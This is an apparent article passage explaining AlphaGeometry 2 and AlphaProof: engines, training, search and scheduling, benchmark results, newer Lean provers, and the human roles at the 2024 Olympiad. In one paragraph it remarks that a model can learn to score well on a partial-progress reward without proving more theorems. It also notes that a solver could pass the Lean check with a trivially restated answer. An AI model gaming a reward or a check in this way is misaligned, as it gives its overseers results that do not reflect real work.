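The biggest change was speed. On 25 problems that DDAR cannot solve unaided, the old engine took 1,180 seconds on average to derive everything it could, and the new one took 3.4 seconds. Part of the speedup comes from rewriting the Gaussian elimination in C++, and part from a better search method. To find similar triangles, for example, the new engine computes a label for each triangle's shape and looks for repeated labels. The old method could, in the worst case, take time proportional to the eighth power of the number of points.

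A faster engine also produces more and better data. Chervonyi and colleagues generated about 300 million theorems, from figures up to twice as large as before and with proofs up to ten times as long. Half the examples contain auxiliary points, up from 9%. When pruning, the program tries dropping each point once instead of trying every subset of points, so the work grows linearly with the size of the figure rather than exponentially.

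The language models are now based on Google's Gemini. Along with the problem, each now also receives the facts that DDAR can already derive, the further facts it could derive if the goal were true, and the remaining facts that hold numerically in the diagram. Several searches run in parallel with different models and settings, and share any new facts they prove about the original figure.

The test set for this version covers all 45 Olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, which become 50 after some are split in two. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42, compared with 27 for the first version and an average of 40.9 for gold medallists. Six of the eight problems it missed could not be expressed in its language. It also solved 20 of 30 problems from the hardest end of the Olympiad's shortlists, none of which had appeared in the contest. At the 2025 Olympiad, it solved the geometry problem from its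 English statement in 20 seconds.

### One extra point

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaGeometry 2 solved Problem 4 within 30 seconds by adding a single point. Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the problems, gave the solution the full seven points.

The problem concerns a triangle ABC with AB < AC < BC. Its incircle, the circle that touches all three sides, has centre I. A point X on BC, other than C, is such that the line through X parallel to AC touches the incircle. Likewise Y, other than B, lies on BC, and the line through Y parallel to AB touches the incircle. The line AI meets the circle through A, B and C again at P. Finally, K and L are the midpoints of AC and AB. The task is to prove that

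$$\angle KIL + \angle YPX = 180^\circ.$$

The angle KIL is awkward because its sides run from the incircle's centre to two midpoints, and there is no simple way to get its size from the angles of the triangle alone. Contestants typically use trigonometry or complex numbers, which DDAR lacks. The model proposed a point E on the line BI such that AEB is a right angle. The proof then runs as follows, with a few intermediate steps filled in.

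1. Triangles ABE and YBI are similar. Both contain half of the triangle's angle at B, and both have a right angle, at E and at I.
2. Since AEB is a right angle, the midpoint L is equally far from A, B and E. By a standard fact, P is equally far from B, C and I. Triangles ALE and IPC are therefore both isosceles, and since their angles at L and P both equal the angle ABC, they are similar. This gives AL/CP = AE/CI.
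3. Triangles AEI and CIX are similar too. They have right angles at E and I, and their angles at A and C both equal half of the angle ACB. This gives AE/CI = AI/CX.
4. Together these ratios give AL/CP = AI/CX. The angles LAI and PCX both equal half of the angle BAC, so triangles ALI and CPX are similar, and ∠AIL = ∠CXP.
5. Further ratios, including those from ABE and YBI, make AKI similar to BPY in the same way, so ∠AIK = ∠BYP.
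6. The angle KIL is the sum of AIK and AIL, so it equals the sum of two angles of the triangle XYP. The third angle of that triangle is YPX, and the three add up to 180°.

E does nothing very deep here. It gives the midpoint L a right-angled triangle to belong to, and from there the proof is bookkeeping of the kind at which DDAR excels. (The published commentary on the solution pairs ∠AIL with ∠CPX instead of ∠CXP. That must be a slip, because in a nearly equilateral triangle those two angles are close to 60° and 90°.)

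### What the engine takes from the picture

The last step above relies on the points along BC being in the order B, X, Y, C, which most readers will take from a sketch. DDAR avoids many such questions by measuring angles between whole lines. It may still need to check that two points are distinct, that one length is less than another, or that the vertices of two triangles run in the same direction, clockwise or anticlockwise. It checks these facts against a numerical diagram, a set of coordinates that satisfies the conditions of the problem.

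A diagram, though, shows only one of the figures that the statement allows. If the triangles' vertices run in the same direction in this figure but not in all the others, the proof covers only some cases. AlphaGeometry 2 at least includes such checks as explicit steps in its proofs, so a reader can see where a proof depends on them.

Translating a problem into AlphaGeometry's language can also remove a requirement about the order of points. In Problem 1 of the 2004 Olympiad, contestants had to show that a certain point lies between B and C, but the translated version required only that it lie on the line BC. Trinh and colleagues used traceback to find that the proof never used one of the premises. The result is therefore more general than the translated problem, but neither the proof nor the generalisation shows that the point lies between B and C.

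The 12% of problems that the language cannot express involve inequalities, solid geometry, nonlinear equations or a variable number of points, such as a polygon with *n* sides. Chervonyi and colleagues wrote several pages of rules that DDAR would need for inequalities, but did not implement them.

AlphaGeometry has no separate kernel to check the deductions its engine finds, so their correctness also depends on the engine's own code. *The Topological Dual of a Dataset* (2026) notes that nobody has formally proved the engine sound. *Euclean* (2026), a project on stating geometry problems in Lean, similarly objects to special-purpose geometry languages because they add custom code that everyone has to trust but few people have examined.

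*Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) identifies a false proof among those published for the first version of AlphaGeometry. In the proof for Problem 1 of 2020, the ninth step assumes that three points lie on a line, which the proof never establishes. The paper therefore credits AlphaGeometry with 24 of the 30 problems, not 25. A few bad examples among 100 million would hardly have hurt the training, but here the same engine also certified the solution. A human reader had to catch the mistake, which was possible only because DDAR's proofs are short and legible.

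### How much the learning added

An entirely different approach to geometry needs no auxiliary points. Put B at (0, 0), C at (*c*, 0), A at (*a*, *b*) and H at (*x*, *y*). The two premises of the altitude theorem, CH ⊥ AB and BH ⊥ AC, become

$$p_1 = a(x-c)+by = 0, \qquad p_2 = (a-c)x+by = 0,$$

and the conclusion, AH ⊥ BC, becomes *q* = *c*(*x* − *a*) = 0. But *q* is simply *p*₁ − *p*₂, so if both premises hold, the conclusion does too. D and E never come up.

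Wu's method, which the mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün published in 1978, does this kind of elimination systematically and in principle settles any theorem that equations can express. It also identifies the degenerate cases to exclude, such as a triangle whose corners lie on one line. But the polynomials can become enormous, and the output gives a human reader no explanation.

Trinh and colleagues credited Wu's method with solving 10 of the 30 problems. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) retranslated the problems and solved 15 with it, although their software could not express four of the 30. Fourteen of the 15 took less than five seconds each on a laptop. Wu's method and the original DDAR together solved 21, without any machine learning. Wu's method solved two problems that the full AlphaGeometry had not.

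Duan and colleagues dropped the language model and added auxiliary points at random. Their own version of the engine solved 25 of the 30 problems this way. When they favoured points with a visible special property, such as a midpoint that also lies on an existing circle, it solved 28.

| Method | Source of extra points | Solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| First DDAR | None | 14 |
| Wu's method, as run by Sinha and colleagues | None needed | 15 |
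| First DDAR with hand-written rules | Human rules of thumb | 18 |
| First DDAR and Wu's method | None | 21 |
| First AlphaGeometry | Trained model | 25 (24 after Duan and colleagues' correction) |
| Duan and colleagues' engine | Random choice | 25 |
| Duan and colleagues' engine | Numerical rules of thumb | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | Several trained models | 30 |

This comparison doesn't establish that the neural network was unnecessary, because the random guesses were paired with a better deduction engine than AlphaGeometry's model had. Duan and colleagues' engine runs about 20 times faster than the first DDAR and can handle two names for one point. They also tested on 409 problems with difficulty ratings. Random points solved 50%, AlphaGeometry 43% and their rules of thumb 64%, but to fit one 64-core machine they had to run AlphaGeometry with a much smaller search than the original. On the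 71 problems in the middle of the difficulty range, random points and AlphaGeometry both fell to 18%, while the rules of thumb solved 41%.

Chervonyi and colleagues' figures separate the effect of training from that of engine speed more cleanly. AlphaGeometry 2's engine alone solves 16 of the 50 problems. Adding one language model trained for only 250 steps raises the total to 27, and a single search with a fully trained model reaches 38. The gain from 27 to 38 is hard to credit to anything but learning. The gain from 16 to 27 may come more from trying many varied proposals, since even the trained model solves only two of the 26 problems that need extra points when limited to its single most likely answer. Running the same engine with random points and the same computing budget would test this.

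Training also doesn't seem to require hundreds of millions of examples. *Euclid-Omni* (2026) describes a model, already trained on general mathematics, that was then trained on only 100,000 synthetic problems with constructions. Paired with its own solver, it solved 22 of the 30 problems, while general-purpose models that were only given instructions added little. On this evidence, AlphaGeometry worked mostly because its fast, exact engine could test many guesses. The trained model made the guesses good enough for the harder problems.

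More recent work brings the algebra and the geometry together, and puts both under Lean. Shen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MechGeo*, have a general language model plan a geometric proof and hand suitable steps to computer algebra software. For a goal *q* and premises *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the software looks for multipliers that satisfy

$$q = c_1p_1 + c_2p_2 + \dots + c_np_n.$$

In the altitude theorem the multipliers are 1 and −1. In other problems they can be very hard to find, but Lean can check them by multiplying out. Shen and colleagues now have kernel-checked proofs of 44 Olympiad problems from 2000 to 2026. The system found counterexamples to 14 of the original statements, which experts had to repair before they could be proved. Gaps in Mathlib were the reason for keeping geometry out of Lean in 2024, but that reason largely no longer applies to problems like these.

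## AlphaProof: reinforcement learning from Lean's verdict

In 2024 Lean could already state problems in the Olympiad's other subjects, algebra, number theory and combinatorics, and its kernel could check their proofs. But Lean does not derive theorems by itself, so it could not give AlphaProof solved examples in advance, whereas DDAR had given AlphaGeometry a hundred million. AlphaProof had to produce most of its examples by attempting proofs, and Lean's verdict determined which attempts it learned from.

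### A game for one player

Hubert and colleagues treat proving as a game. Each position is a proof state, and each move is a tactic, which AlphaProof's neural network writes as text. Lean runs the tactic and returns either an error or a new proof state. AlphaProof wins if Lean accepts a complete proof and fails if the computing budget runs out first.

Problem 2 of the 2020 Olympiad gives an idea of how much one move can do. The task is to prove that if *a* ≥ *b* ≥ *c* ≥ *d* > 0 and *a* + *b* + *c* + *d* = 1, then

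$$(a+2b+3c+4d)\,a^a b^b c^c d^d < 1.$$

AlphaProof's proof has two moves. The first brings in a standard inequality from Mathlib between two kinds of average, from which it follows that

$$a^a b^b c^c d^d \le a^2+b^2+c^2+d^2.$$

This removes the awkward exponents. The second move calls `nlinarith`, a tactic that looks for a way to combine known inequalities, and gives it a list of facts to try. `nlinarith` then does all the remaining algebra.

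Each tactic lowers the score by one point, so shorter proofs score better. AlphaProof runs a single search for the whole attempt and can go back to any earlier position. Unlike a chess player, it has no opponent and never has to commit to a move.

### Three stages of training

The network has 3 billion parameters. It takes a proof state and outputs a policy, which suggests six tactics at a time, and a value, which estimates how many more tactics the proof will need.

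In the first stage, pre-training, the network learned to predict text by going through about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of public code and mathematics roughly 50 times. Hubert and colleagues excluded all Lean code so that the network could not memorise formal proofs of the test problems.

The second stage taught it Lean. The examples were about 300,000 pairs from Mathlib, each consisting of a proof state and the tactic that a person used there. The policy learned to imitate these tactics, and the value learned to estimate the distance to the end of a proof. This stage was cheap, at about 10 TPU-days. (A TPU is one of Google's chips for AI, and a TPU-day is one chip running for a day.)

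Reinforcement learning was the third stage and took about 80,000 TPU-days. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove formal statements, most of which an AI model had translated from ordinary mathematical language. Whenever it succeeded, the steps went into a store of up to 60 million pairs of states and tactics. Each training batch contained 90% pairs from this store and 10% from Mathlib. Hubert and colleagues report a million training steps of 4,096 pairs each for this stage, or about four billion examples counting repeats, compared with about two million examples in the Mathlib stage.

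AlphaProof therefore learns by imitating its own successes. AlphaGo Zero also learned from lost games, because a loss in Go is a definite result. But when a proof search fails, the statement may be unprovable, or the proof may have been one tactic away when the search budget ran out. AlphaProof's training discards these attempts, which keeps mistaken labels out of the data. However, the value output then trains only on positions from finished proofs, with no examples of dead ends.

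The recipe also works on a small scale. In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) rebuilt it with public data and trained the system by reinforcement learning for 45 hours on one machine with eight graphics processors and two supporting machines. With 16 attempts per problem, NanoProof solved 50.8% of the test problems in miniF2F, a benchmark of mostly school-competition problems. It used less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing power, but it can't yet solve Olympiad problems.

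### Choosing the next tactic

AlphaProof's search builds a tree of proof states in rounds called simulations. Each simulation starts from the original statement and follows promising tactics to an unexplored state. There the network proposes six tactics and Lean runs them. The search drops any that fail and merges those that lead to the same state. The network also estimates how far the state is from a finished proof, and the search uses this estimate to update its estimates for every step on the path.

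On the way down, the search chooses the tactic *a* at state *s* with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)^{1/\tau}\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{N(s,a)+1},\qquad Q(s,a)=0.99^{\,T(s,a)-1}.$$

*T* is the estimated number of tactics left, including *a*. *Q* is therefore 1 for a tactic that finishes the proof and about 0.91 for one that leaves nine more to find. *N* is the number of times the search has tried a tactic, so the other term favours tactics it has tried less often. The factor *c* sets how strong this preference is and grows with the number of visits to the state.

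The remaining factor, *π*, is the probability that the policy gives to the tactic. It matters little here because Hubert and colleagues set *τ* to 200. If the network gives one tactic 500 times the probability of another, the more likely one gets only about 3% more weight. The policy has its main effect earlier, when it determines which six tactics enter the tree.

The search can request six more moves at a state it visits often, but under the published settings this first happens after about 2,150 visits. The shortest training attempts run only 250 simulations, so they never consider more than six opening moves.

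### Why the hardest part counts

Some tactics split a goal into several, as `constructor` did in the proof of `swap`. AlphaProof then has to prove every part, whereas a player in a board game needs only one good continuation. The search therefore can't value the tactic by its best continuation.

Suppose three tactics are available for some goal, and the network estimates how many further tactics each remaining part needs:

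```
goal
├── tactic A ── part 1: 2 more    AND   part 2: 30 more
├── tactic B ── one goal: 12 more
└── tactic C ── part 1: 8 more    AND   part 2: 9 more
```

The best choice depends on how the search combines the parts. Counting the first tactic as one step, the totals are:

| Tactic | Counting the easiest part | Adding up all parts | Counting the hardest part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **3** | 33 | 31 |
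| B | 13 | **13** | 13 |
| C | 9 | 18 | **10** |

The first rule is wrong. It picks A because one part is nearly finished, and would still pick A if the other part were impossible.

When a goal splits, Hubert and colleagues count only the hardest part toward the proof's length, because this encourages AlphaProof to split goals into parts of similar difficulty. Under this rule, the proof of `swap` has length two, although it contains three tactics, because each branch needs only one tactic after the split. Adding up the parts would also be reasonable, and would lead to the fewest tactics overall.

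The same idea determines what the search tries next. After choosing C, it tends to work on the nine-step part first. If that part can't be proved, the search has wasted no effort on the other.

This works only if the parts are independent. Kripner and Straka give the example of proving *a* ≤ *c* by finding some *m* with *a* ≤ *m* and *m* ≤ *c*. If a search treated the two inequalities as separate goals, it could take *m* = *a* in the first and *m* = *c* in the second, and "prove" that any number is at most any other. NanoProof therefore keeps such goals together until it has chosen *m*.

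### A scheduler in place of an opponent

AlphaGo Zero always had a well-matched opponent because it played against itself, so it kept winning some games and losing others. A list of theorems does not get harder as AlphaProof improves, and at any given moment most theorems on it will be too easy or too hard for AlphaProof to learn much from.

Hubert and colleagues use a scheduler, which they call the matchmaker, to pick problems near the edge of AlphaProof's ability. It gives each problem a weight based on its recent record:

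| Record so far | Weight |
|---|---|
| New, fewer than 8 attempts, or a mix of successes and failures | 1 |
| Still unsolved after that | 0.1 |
| Proved 12 times in a row | 0.001 |
| Disproved | 0 |

A problem that AlphaProof sometimes solves is ten times as likely to be picked as one it has never solved, and a thousand times as likely as one it has mastered. NanoProof's scheduler also gives less weight to any theorem with a known one-tactic proof, since no shorter proof exists.

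The scheduler sets the search effort too. A new problem gets 250 simulations. Each recent failure multiplies this by 1.17, up to a limit of 16,000, so after *f* failures the budget is

$$\min(16{,}000,\; 250 \times 1.17^{f}).$$

After eight failures the budget is about 880 simulations, and after 26 it is about 14,800. The 27th failure would raise it to about 17,300, which is above the maximum, so from then on the problem gets the maximum if the scheduler's record of recent attempts goes back that far. By that point AlphaProof would have run about 100,000 simulations on the problem. AlphaProof therefore attempts hard problems less often but searches longer on each attempt.

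In half of all attempts, AlphaProof tries to disprove the statement. A custom tactic replaces the goal with its negation, and AlphaProof then searches for a proof in the usual way. For example, the claim that *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every whole number *n* holds from 0 to 39 but fails at 40, where the value is 41². AlphaProof could never prove this claim, but it could disprove it with that one counterexample. This lets AlphaProof learn from false statements, but every attempt to disprove a true statement is wasted.

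During training, AlphaProof proved or disproved a growing share of its problems, leaving only a fraction undecided. The final network solves about 30% of past non-geometry Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations each, a rate that earlier versions could not reach even with far longer searches.

### Training on variants of one problem

A problem that AlphaProof never solves adds no examples to the training data, so the network learns nothing from it, however many attempts the scheduler assigns.

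AlphaProof uses test-time reinforcement learning, further training on variants of the one problem it is trying to solve. Gemini writes most of the variants. Hubert and colleagues prompt it with examples from a collection of 791 problems paired with variants. Some variants simplify or generalise the problem, while others state a lemma that might help or a step that might occur in a proof. A separate program creates other variants by making small systematic changes, such as altering an assumption. Promising variants become starting points for more, in up to 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands.

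For the 2020 inequality, useful variants could include the special case *c* = *d*, or the statement that remains after the first move:

$$(a+2b+3c+4d)(a^2+b^2+c^2+d^2) < 1.$$

If AlphaProof can prove this second statement but not the original, the proof goes into the training data, and the network learns from it which facts `nlinarith` needs. Proving the original then takes only one more step.

A copy of the main network trains on the original problem and its variants in the same loop as before. The search budget now starts at 125 simulations and doubles with each failure, so it reaches 16,000 after seven failures instead of 27. A quarter of the training examples come from Mathlib and from the main network's own output, presumably so that the copy doesn't lose its general skills. When AlphaProof proves the original problem, it stops working on the variants too.

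Lean checks that every variant is a well-formed statement, but nobody needs to check that it is true or relevant. A false variant can still produce a disproof, and an irrelevant one only wastes computing time. The method depends on Gemini to suggest some variants that lead towards the solution, because Lean can verify each step but cannot suggest one.

### What more computing power achieved

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on 258 past Olympiad problems, which experts had stated in Lean, and on 189 problems from the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates. They had removed similar problems from its training data. The first two budgets below are for search alone, and the other two are for test-time reinforcement learning.

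| Subject (number of problems) | 2 TPU-minutes | 12 TPU-hours | 50 TPU-days | 500 TPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Olympiad, all (258)** | 33.2% | 43.7% | 53.9% | 58.3% |
| Algebra (107) | 44.8% | 53.1% | 67.9% | 72.6% |
| Number theory (74) | 38.6% | 61.3% | 70.3% | 75.7% |
| Combinatorics (77) | 11.2% | 13.5% | 17.6% | 20.3% |
| **Putnam, all (189)** | 27.9% | 39.4% | 45.5% | 56.1% |
| Algebra (78) | 26.9% | 41.2% | 48.7% | 61.5% |
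| Analysis (57) | 40.1% | 43.0% | 51.8% | 64.3% |
| Number theory (33) | 27.2% | 39.5% | 57.6% | 66.7% |
| Geometry (20) | 4.3% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 35.0% |
| Linear algebra (18) | 16.5% | 16.7% | 27.8% | 38.9% |

The budgets are averages per problem. At the highest budget, the Olympiad set would have taken 129,000 TPU-days, more than the main stage of reinforcement learning. AlphaProof solves about 15 percentage points more of the Olympiad problems at that budget than with the 12-hour search, and about 17 points more of the Putnam problems.

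Test-time training doesn't always beat a longer search. On Putnam geometry problems, the 12-hour search did better than either of the larger budgets, but there were only 20 problems, so the difference amounts to one or two solutions. The result may also be due to Hubert and colleagues testing the specialist networks with only 4,000 simulations per problem.

The largest contrast in the Olympiad set is between number theory and combinatorics. As computing power grows 360,000-fold from the smallest budget to the largest, the number of solved problems rises from about 29 to 56 in number theory and from about 9 to 16 in combinatorics. Both nearly double, but AlphaProof still fails on four out of five combinatorics problems after more than a year of chip time on each.

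### No credit for a near miss

Lean's verdict is extremely reliable but sparse. AlphaProof gets the same feedback for a proof with one missing step as for a string of useless tactics, and its training discards both.

*MathAdv* (2026), a study of theorem provers, found that many failed proofs start from a reasonable idea but go wrong because a step is missing, a tactic doesn't suit the goal or a lemma doesn't exist.

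*VERITAS* (2026) works through a proof that if a number greater than 10 is both a square and a cube, it is at least 64. A language model assumed the opposite, that *n* = *x*² = *t*³ is less than 64. It then showed that *x* is less than 8, and Lean accepted this step. Next it had to show that *t* is less than 4. This is true, but the model relied on the tactic `nlinarith`, which could not prove it. All five attempts failed at this step. If training depended only on the final verdict, all five would be useless. VERITAS kept the accepted steps and used Lean's error message to guide the next attempt. It proved the missing bound from the fact that larger numbers have larger cubes, which left only a few cases to check.

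AlphaProof's search can recover in the same way. The state after "*x* is less than 8" would stay in the tree, and the search could try other tactics from it. The information is lost only if the whole attempt fails, because the next attempt starts a new tree and the network has learned nothing from the old one.

An obvious remedy is to use more of Lean's output for training. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) gave one score to the tactics before the first error in a failed proof and another to everything from the error onwards. This did better than the plain verdict in most of their tests, but the gains were small. With 64 attempts per problem, one model's score on miniF2F went from 56.7% to 59.2%, and its score on ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, did not improve (19.1% before and 19.0% after).

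A valid proof step is not always useful. In a typical NanoProof run, 18% of otherwise valid tactics led back to a goal that the search had already passed through. AlphaProof's finished proofs also contain pointless steps. Its published solution to a Putnam problem about an integral includes a separate case in which there are no real numbers. Lean accepts this because the case is easy to rule out, and AlphaProof's scoring penalizes the detour only slightly. A training signal that rewarded every valid step would encourage such detours.

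Progress is just as hard to measure by counting goals. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) describes a reward based on how many goals are open before and after each tactic. By that measure, the first step of `swap`, `constructor`, counts as a setback because it turns one goal into two, even though the proof needs it.

Any measure of partial progress is a guess about what leads to a proof, and a model can learn to score well on it without proving more theorems. Test-time reinforcement learning avoids this problem. When AlphaProof proves an easier variant of the target theorem, the reward works something like partial credit, but it is for a complete proof that Lean has checked. I think this is the best feature of AlphaProof's design, though it takes a lot of compute and only works if AlphaProof can prove some of the variants.

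Lean's sparse feedback could help explain AlphaProof's weak results in combinatorics, since a solver that rarely succeeds gets few examples to learn from. But it can't be the only cause, because AlphaProof's share of solved linear algebra problems also started low and more than doubled, although there were only 18 of those problems. The combinatorics training material was probably also worse, since the model that translated problems into Lean translated only a third of its Olympiad test problems correctly in that subject, compared with more than three-quarters in algebra and number theory.

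Some of the problems are also very hard. *ComBench* (2026) had AI models write solutions to Olympiad combinatorics problems and marked them out of seven, so a near miss could earn partial credit. No model got full marks on Problem 5 of 2024, one of the two that AlphaProof failed to solve that year, or on several other Olympiad problems going back to 2009.

### AlphaProof and current provers

In Hubert and colleagues' own comparison, published in November 2025, AlphaProof solved 56.1% of the Putnam test problems and the next best system solved 5.3%. But the comparison left out Seed-Prover, a system from July of that year. Kripner and Straka give Seed-Prover's score on miniF2F as 99.6%, the same as AlphaProof's best. Other provers have since overtaken AlphaProof. *Numina Fuse* (2026) lists five systems that had reported solving all 672 problems in the full PutnamBench collection by the end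 of September 2026. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* gives an average of about six hours and $74 per problem for one of them.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) points out that old competition problems are an imperfect test, because many solutions are online and a model may have memorised them. But systems have also solved newer problems. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), two systems solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition in Lean. A third, Aristotle, reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad and still uses a tree search like AlphaProof's.

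Many of the newest provers have no such search. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) connect a general language model to Lean with a few simple tools. The model edits a proof file, and Lean returns errors and open goals after every edit. When the model submits a proof that fails the final check, it summarizes what worked and what didn't, then continues from there. One successful attempt included 1,123 of these summaries. h1 solved 670 of the 672 PutnamBench problems with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and all six problems of the 2026 Olympiad with GPT-5.6 Sol.

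In this arrangement, the model can read the error message from a failed proof, keep the sound part and repair the rest without any change to its parameters. Lean's feedback guides work on the current problem, whereas in AlphaProof's training only a finished proof could change the network.

Moalla and colleagues also compared h1 with AlphaProof on 100 research problems that mathematicians had already solved in ordinary language. AlphaProof had proved 50 of them in Lean. h1 also proved 50 when it used DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive model that anyone can download, at an estimated cost of less than $0.30 per problem. It proved 78 when it used GPT-5.6 Sol.

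These prices leave out the cost of training the language models, which are newer than AlphaProof and learned from far more general material. Kripner and Straka therefore leave open whether a small network with a tree search could compete with a large language model at equal computing cost. They suggest that the best system may combine the two.

Google DeepMind has built a combination of this kind, AlphaProof Nexus. *OEIS Open* (2026) describes how copies of Gemini write and revise proof outlines in Lean and can call on AlphaProof to fill individual gaps. Moalla and colleagues tested h1 against the full Nexus system on five open problems posed by Paul Erdős, using the same language model in both. h1's simple loop got better results for the money. Five problems are too few to settle whether adding AlphaProof's search to a strong language model is worth the extra cost, but this result gives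 no evidence that it is.

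## What the machines decided and what people did at the 2024 Olympiad

AlphaProof first became known through its results on the six problems of the July 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It solved Problems 1 and 6, both in algebra, and Problem 2, in number theory. AlphaGeometry 2 solved Problem 4, in geometry. Neither system solved Problem 3 or Problem 5, both in combinatorics. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), each of the four solutions earned the full seven points, for a total of 28 out of 42. Gold medals started at 29 points, and 58 of the 609 contestants won one.

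Because software had checked the proofs, it is tempting to think that nobody had to grade them. That is true of the training. But two mathematicians marked the contest solutions, and people did several other jobs as well:

| Task | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Translating the printed problems into formal language | Human experts |
| Guessing the answer, where a problem asked for one | Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted with examples that people had written |
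| Ruling out wrong guesses and proving the right one | AlphaProof |
| Adding a point to the geometry figure and deriving the result | AlphaGeometry 2 |
| Checking the steps | Lean's kernel, or DDAR for geometry |
| Explaining the finished proofs to readers | Human experts |
| Giving marks | Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers |

AlphaProof's developers already had an AI translator, which had produced most of the training problems. In training, a mistranslation only creates a different problem to practise on, but at the Olympiad it could have led AlphaProof to spend days on the wrong theorem.

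### Hundreds of guesses

Four of the six problems asked contestants to find something before proving anything. Problem 1, for example, asks which real numbers *α* make

$$\lfloor \alpha\rfloor+\lfloor 2\alpha\rfloor+\dots+\lfloor n\alpha\rfloor$$

a multiple of *n* for every positive integer *n*, where ⌊*x*⌋ is *x* rounded down to a whole number. Lean can only check a proof of a definite claim, so something has to supply the answer. The theorems that Google DeepMind published include the answers, which led some readers to think that people had given them to AlphaProof. In Wieser's *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (2024), an online discussion among Lean users, Eric Wieser of the AlphaProof team confirmed that the statement AlphaProof received had a blank there.

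Hubert and colleagues, quoted in Wieser's *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025), report that the public Gemini 1.5 Pro model, which could also run Python code, produced hundreds of candidate answers. The right answer was among them for all four problems. Gowers explained at the time that many candidates were equivalent and that simple counterexamples eliminated many others, which left a short list.

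Wrong candidates can be easy to eliminate, as in Problem 1. "All integers" is wrong because for *α* = 1 and *n* = 2 the sum is 1 + 2 = 3, which isn't a multiple of 2. "Only zero" is also wrong, since *α* = 2 gives *n*(*n* + 1), which is always a multiple of *n*. The correct answer is the even integers, and AlphaProof proved it.

Gemini's guesses didn't need justification, since a wrong one could waste only computing time. But a right guess was worth little without a proof. Problem 5 was to find how many attempts a snail needs to be sure of crossing a board of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns with 2,022 hidden monsters. Gemini guessed the correct answer, three, but AlphaProof couldn't prove it.

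### What a Lean proof of Problem 2 settles

Problem 2 asks for all pairs of positive integers *a* and *b* for which the greatest common divisor of *aⁿ* + *b* and *bⁿ* + *a* eventually stops changing as *n* grows. For *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, the two numbers are 35 and 245 at *n* = 5, and their greatest common divisor is 35. At *n* = 6 they are 67 and 731, and it is 1. The divisor never stops changing for this pair. The only pair that works is (1, 1), where the divisor is always 2.

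The human proof in Mathlib's *IMO 2024 Q2* depends on looking at remainders on division by *ab* + 1. With some steps filled in, it goes like this:

1. Neither *a* nor *b* shares a factor with *ab* + 1. By a theorem of Euler, there is therefore a number *φ* such that *aⁿ* and *bⁿ* both leave remainder 1 whenever *n* is a multiple of *φ*.
2. If *n* is one less than a multiple of *φ*, then *aⁿ* leaves the same remainder as −*b*, because multiplying either by *a* gives remainder 1. So *ab* + 1 divides *aⁿ* + *b*, and by the same argument it divides *bⁿ* + *a*.
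3. There are arbitrarily large *n* of this kind. If the greatest common divisor settles at some value *g*, then *ab* + 1 must divide *g*, and hence must divide *aⁿ* + *b* for every large *n*.
4. Now let *n* be a large multiple of *φ*. Then *aⁿ* + *b* leaves the same remainder as 1 + *b*, so *ab* + 1 divides *b* + 1. This is possible only if *a* = 1. Swapping the roles of *a* and *b* gives *b* = 1.

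AlphaProof's proof opens much more strangely, with an induction on the number 12, written as (10)+2, as the mathematician Floris van Doorn pointed out in the discussion. The base case contains all the substance of the argument, and the induction step is trivial. Van Doorn thought that a contestant who wrote this would probably still get full marks, and Lean accepts it just as it would a tidy proof.

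The verdict applies to a formal statement, though, and somebody has to compare that with the printed problem. One way to write Problem 2 in Lean is:

```
def answer : Set (ℕ × ℕ) := sorry

theorem p2 :
    {(a, b) : ℕ × ℕ | 0 < a ∧ 0 < b ∧
      ∃ g N : ℕ, 0 < g ∧ 0 < N ∧
        ∀ n ≥ N, Nat.gcd (a ^ n + b) (b ^ n + a) = g}
    = answer := by
  sorry
```

The symbol ∃ means "there exist" and ∀ means "for all". The solver has to replace both uses of `sorry`, the first with an answer and the second with a proof. The order of the quantifiers is essential. If the translator wrote "for all *n* there exists *g*" instead, *g* could change with *n*, and every pair of positive integers would qualify. Lean would then accept "all pairs" as the answer, with a very short proof. (There are also harmless choices to make. Myers's version in *Imo2024P2* uses a type that contains only positive integers, so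 it doesn't need the conditions 0 < *a* and 0 < *b*.)

A reader also has to judge whether the answer solves the problem or only restates it. A solver could define `answer` as the set of pairs that satisfy the condition, copied word for word from the theorem. The two sides would then be identical, and `rfl` would prove them equal. Myers's *IMO Lean formalization conventions* therefore requires a person to approve the answer, since there is no general automatic test. Checking {(1, 1)} takes a second, but checking a complicated formula could take longer.

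Problem 6 has a subtler trap. It concerns functions *f* on the rational numbers for which, whatever *x* and *y* are,

$$f(x+f(y))=f(x)+y \quad\text{or}\quad f(f(x)+y)=x+f(y).$$

Contestants had to find the smallest *c* such that, for every function *f* satisfying the problem's condition, *f*(*r*) + *f*(−*r*) takes at most *c* different values. The function *f*(*x*) = 2⌊*x*⌋ − *x* gives 0 if *r* is an integer and −2 otherwise, so *c* is at least 2. The hard part is proving that no such function gives more than two values. `Set.ncard`, one of Mathlib's functions for counting the members of a set, returns 0 for an infinite set. If a formal statement used it without also requiring the set to be finite, infinitely many values would count as "at most two". The answer would still be 2, but the solver would no longer have to rule out the infinite case. Myers recommends a different counting function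 for this problem.

### Two human markers

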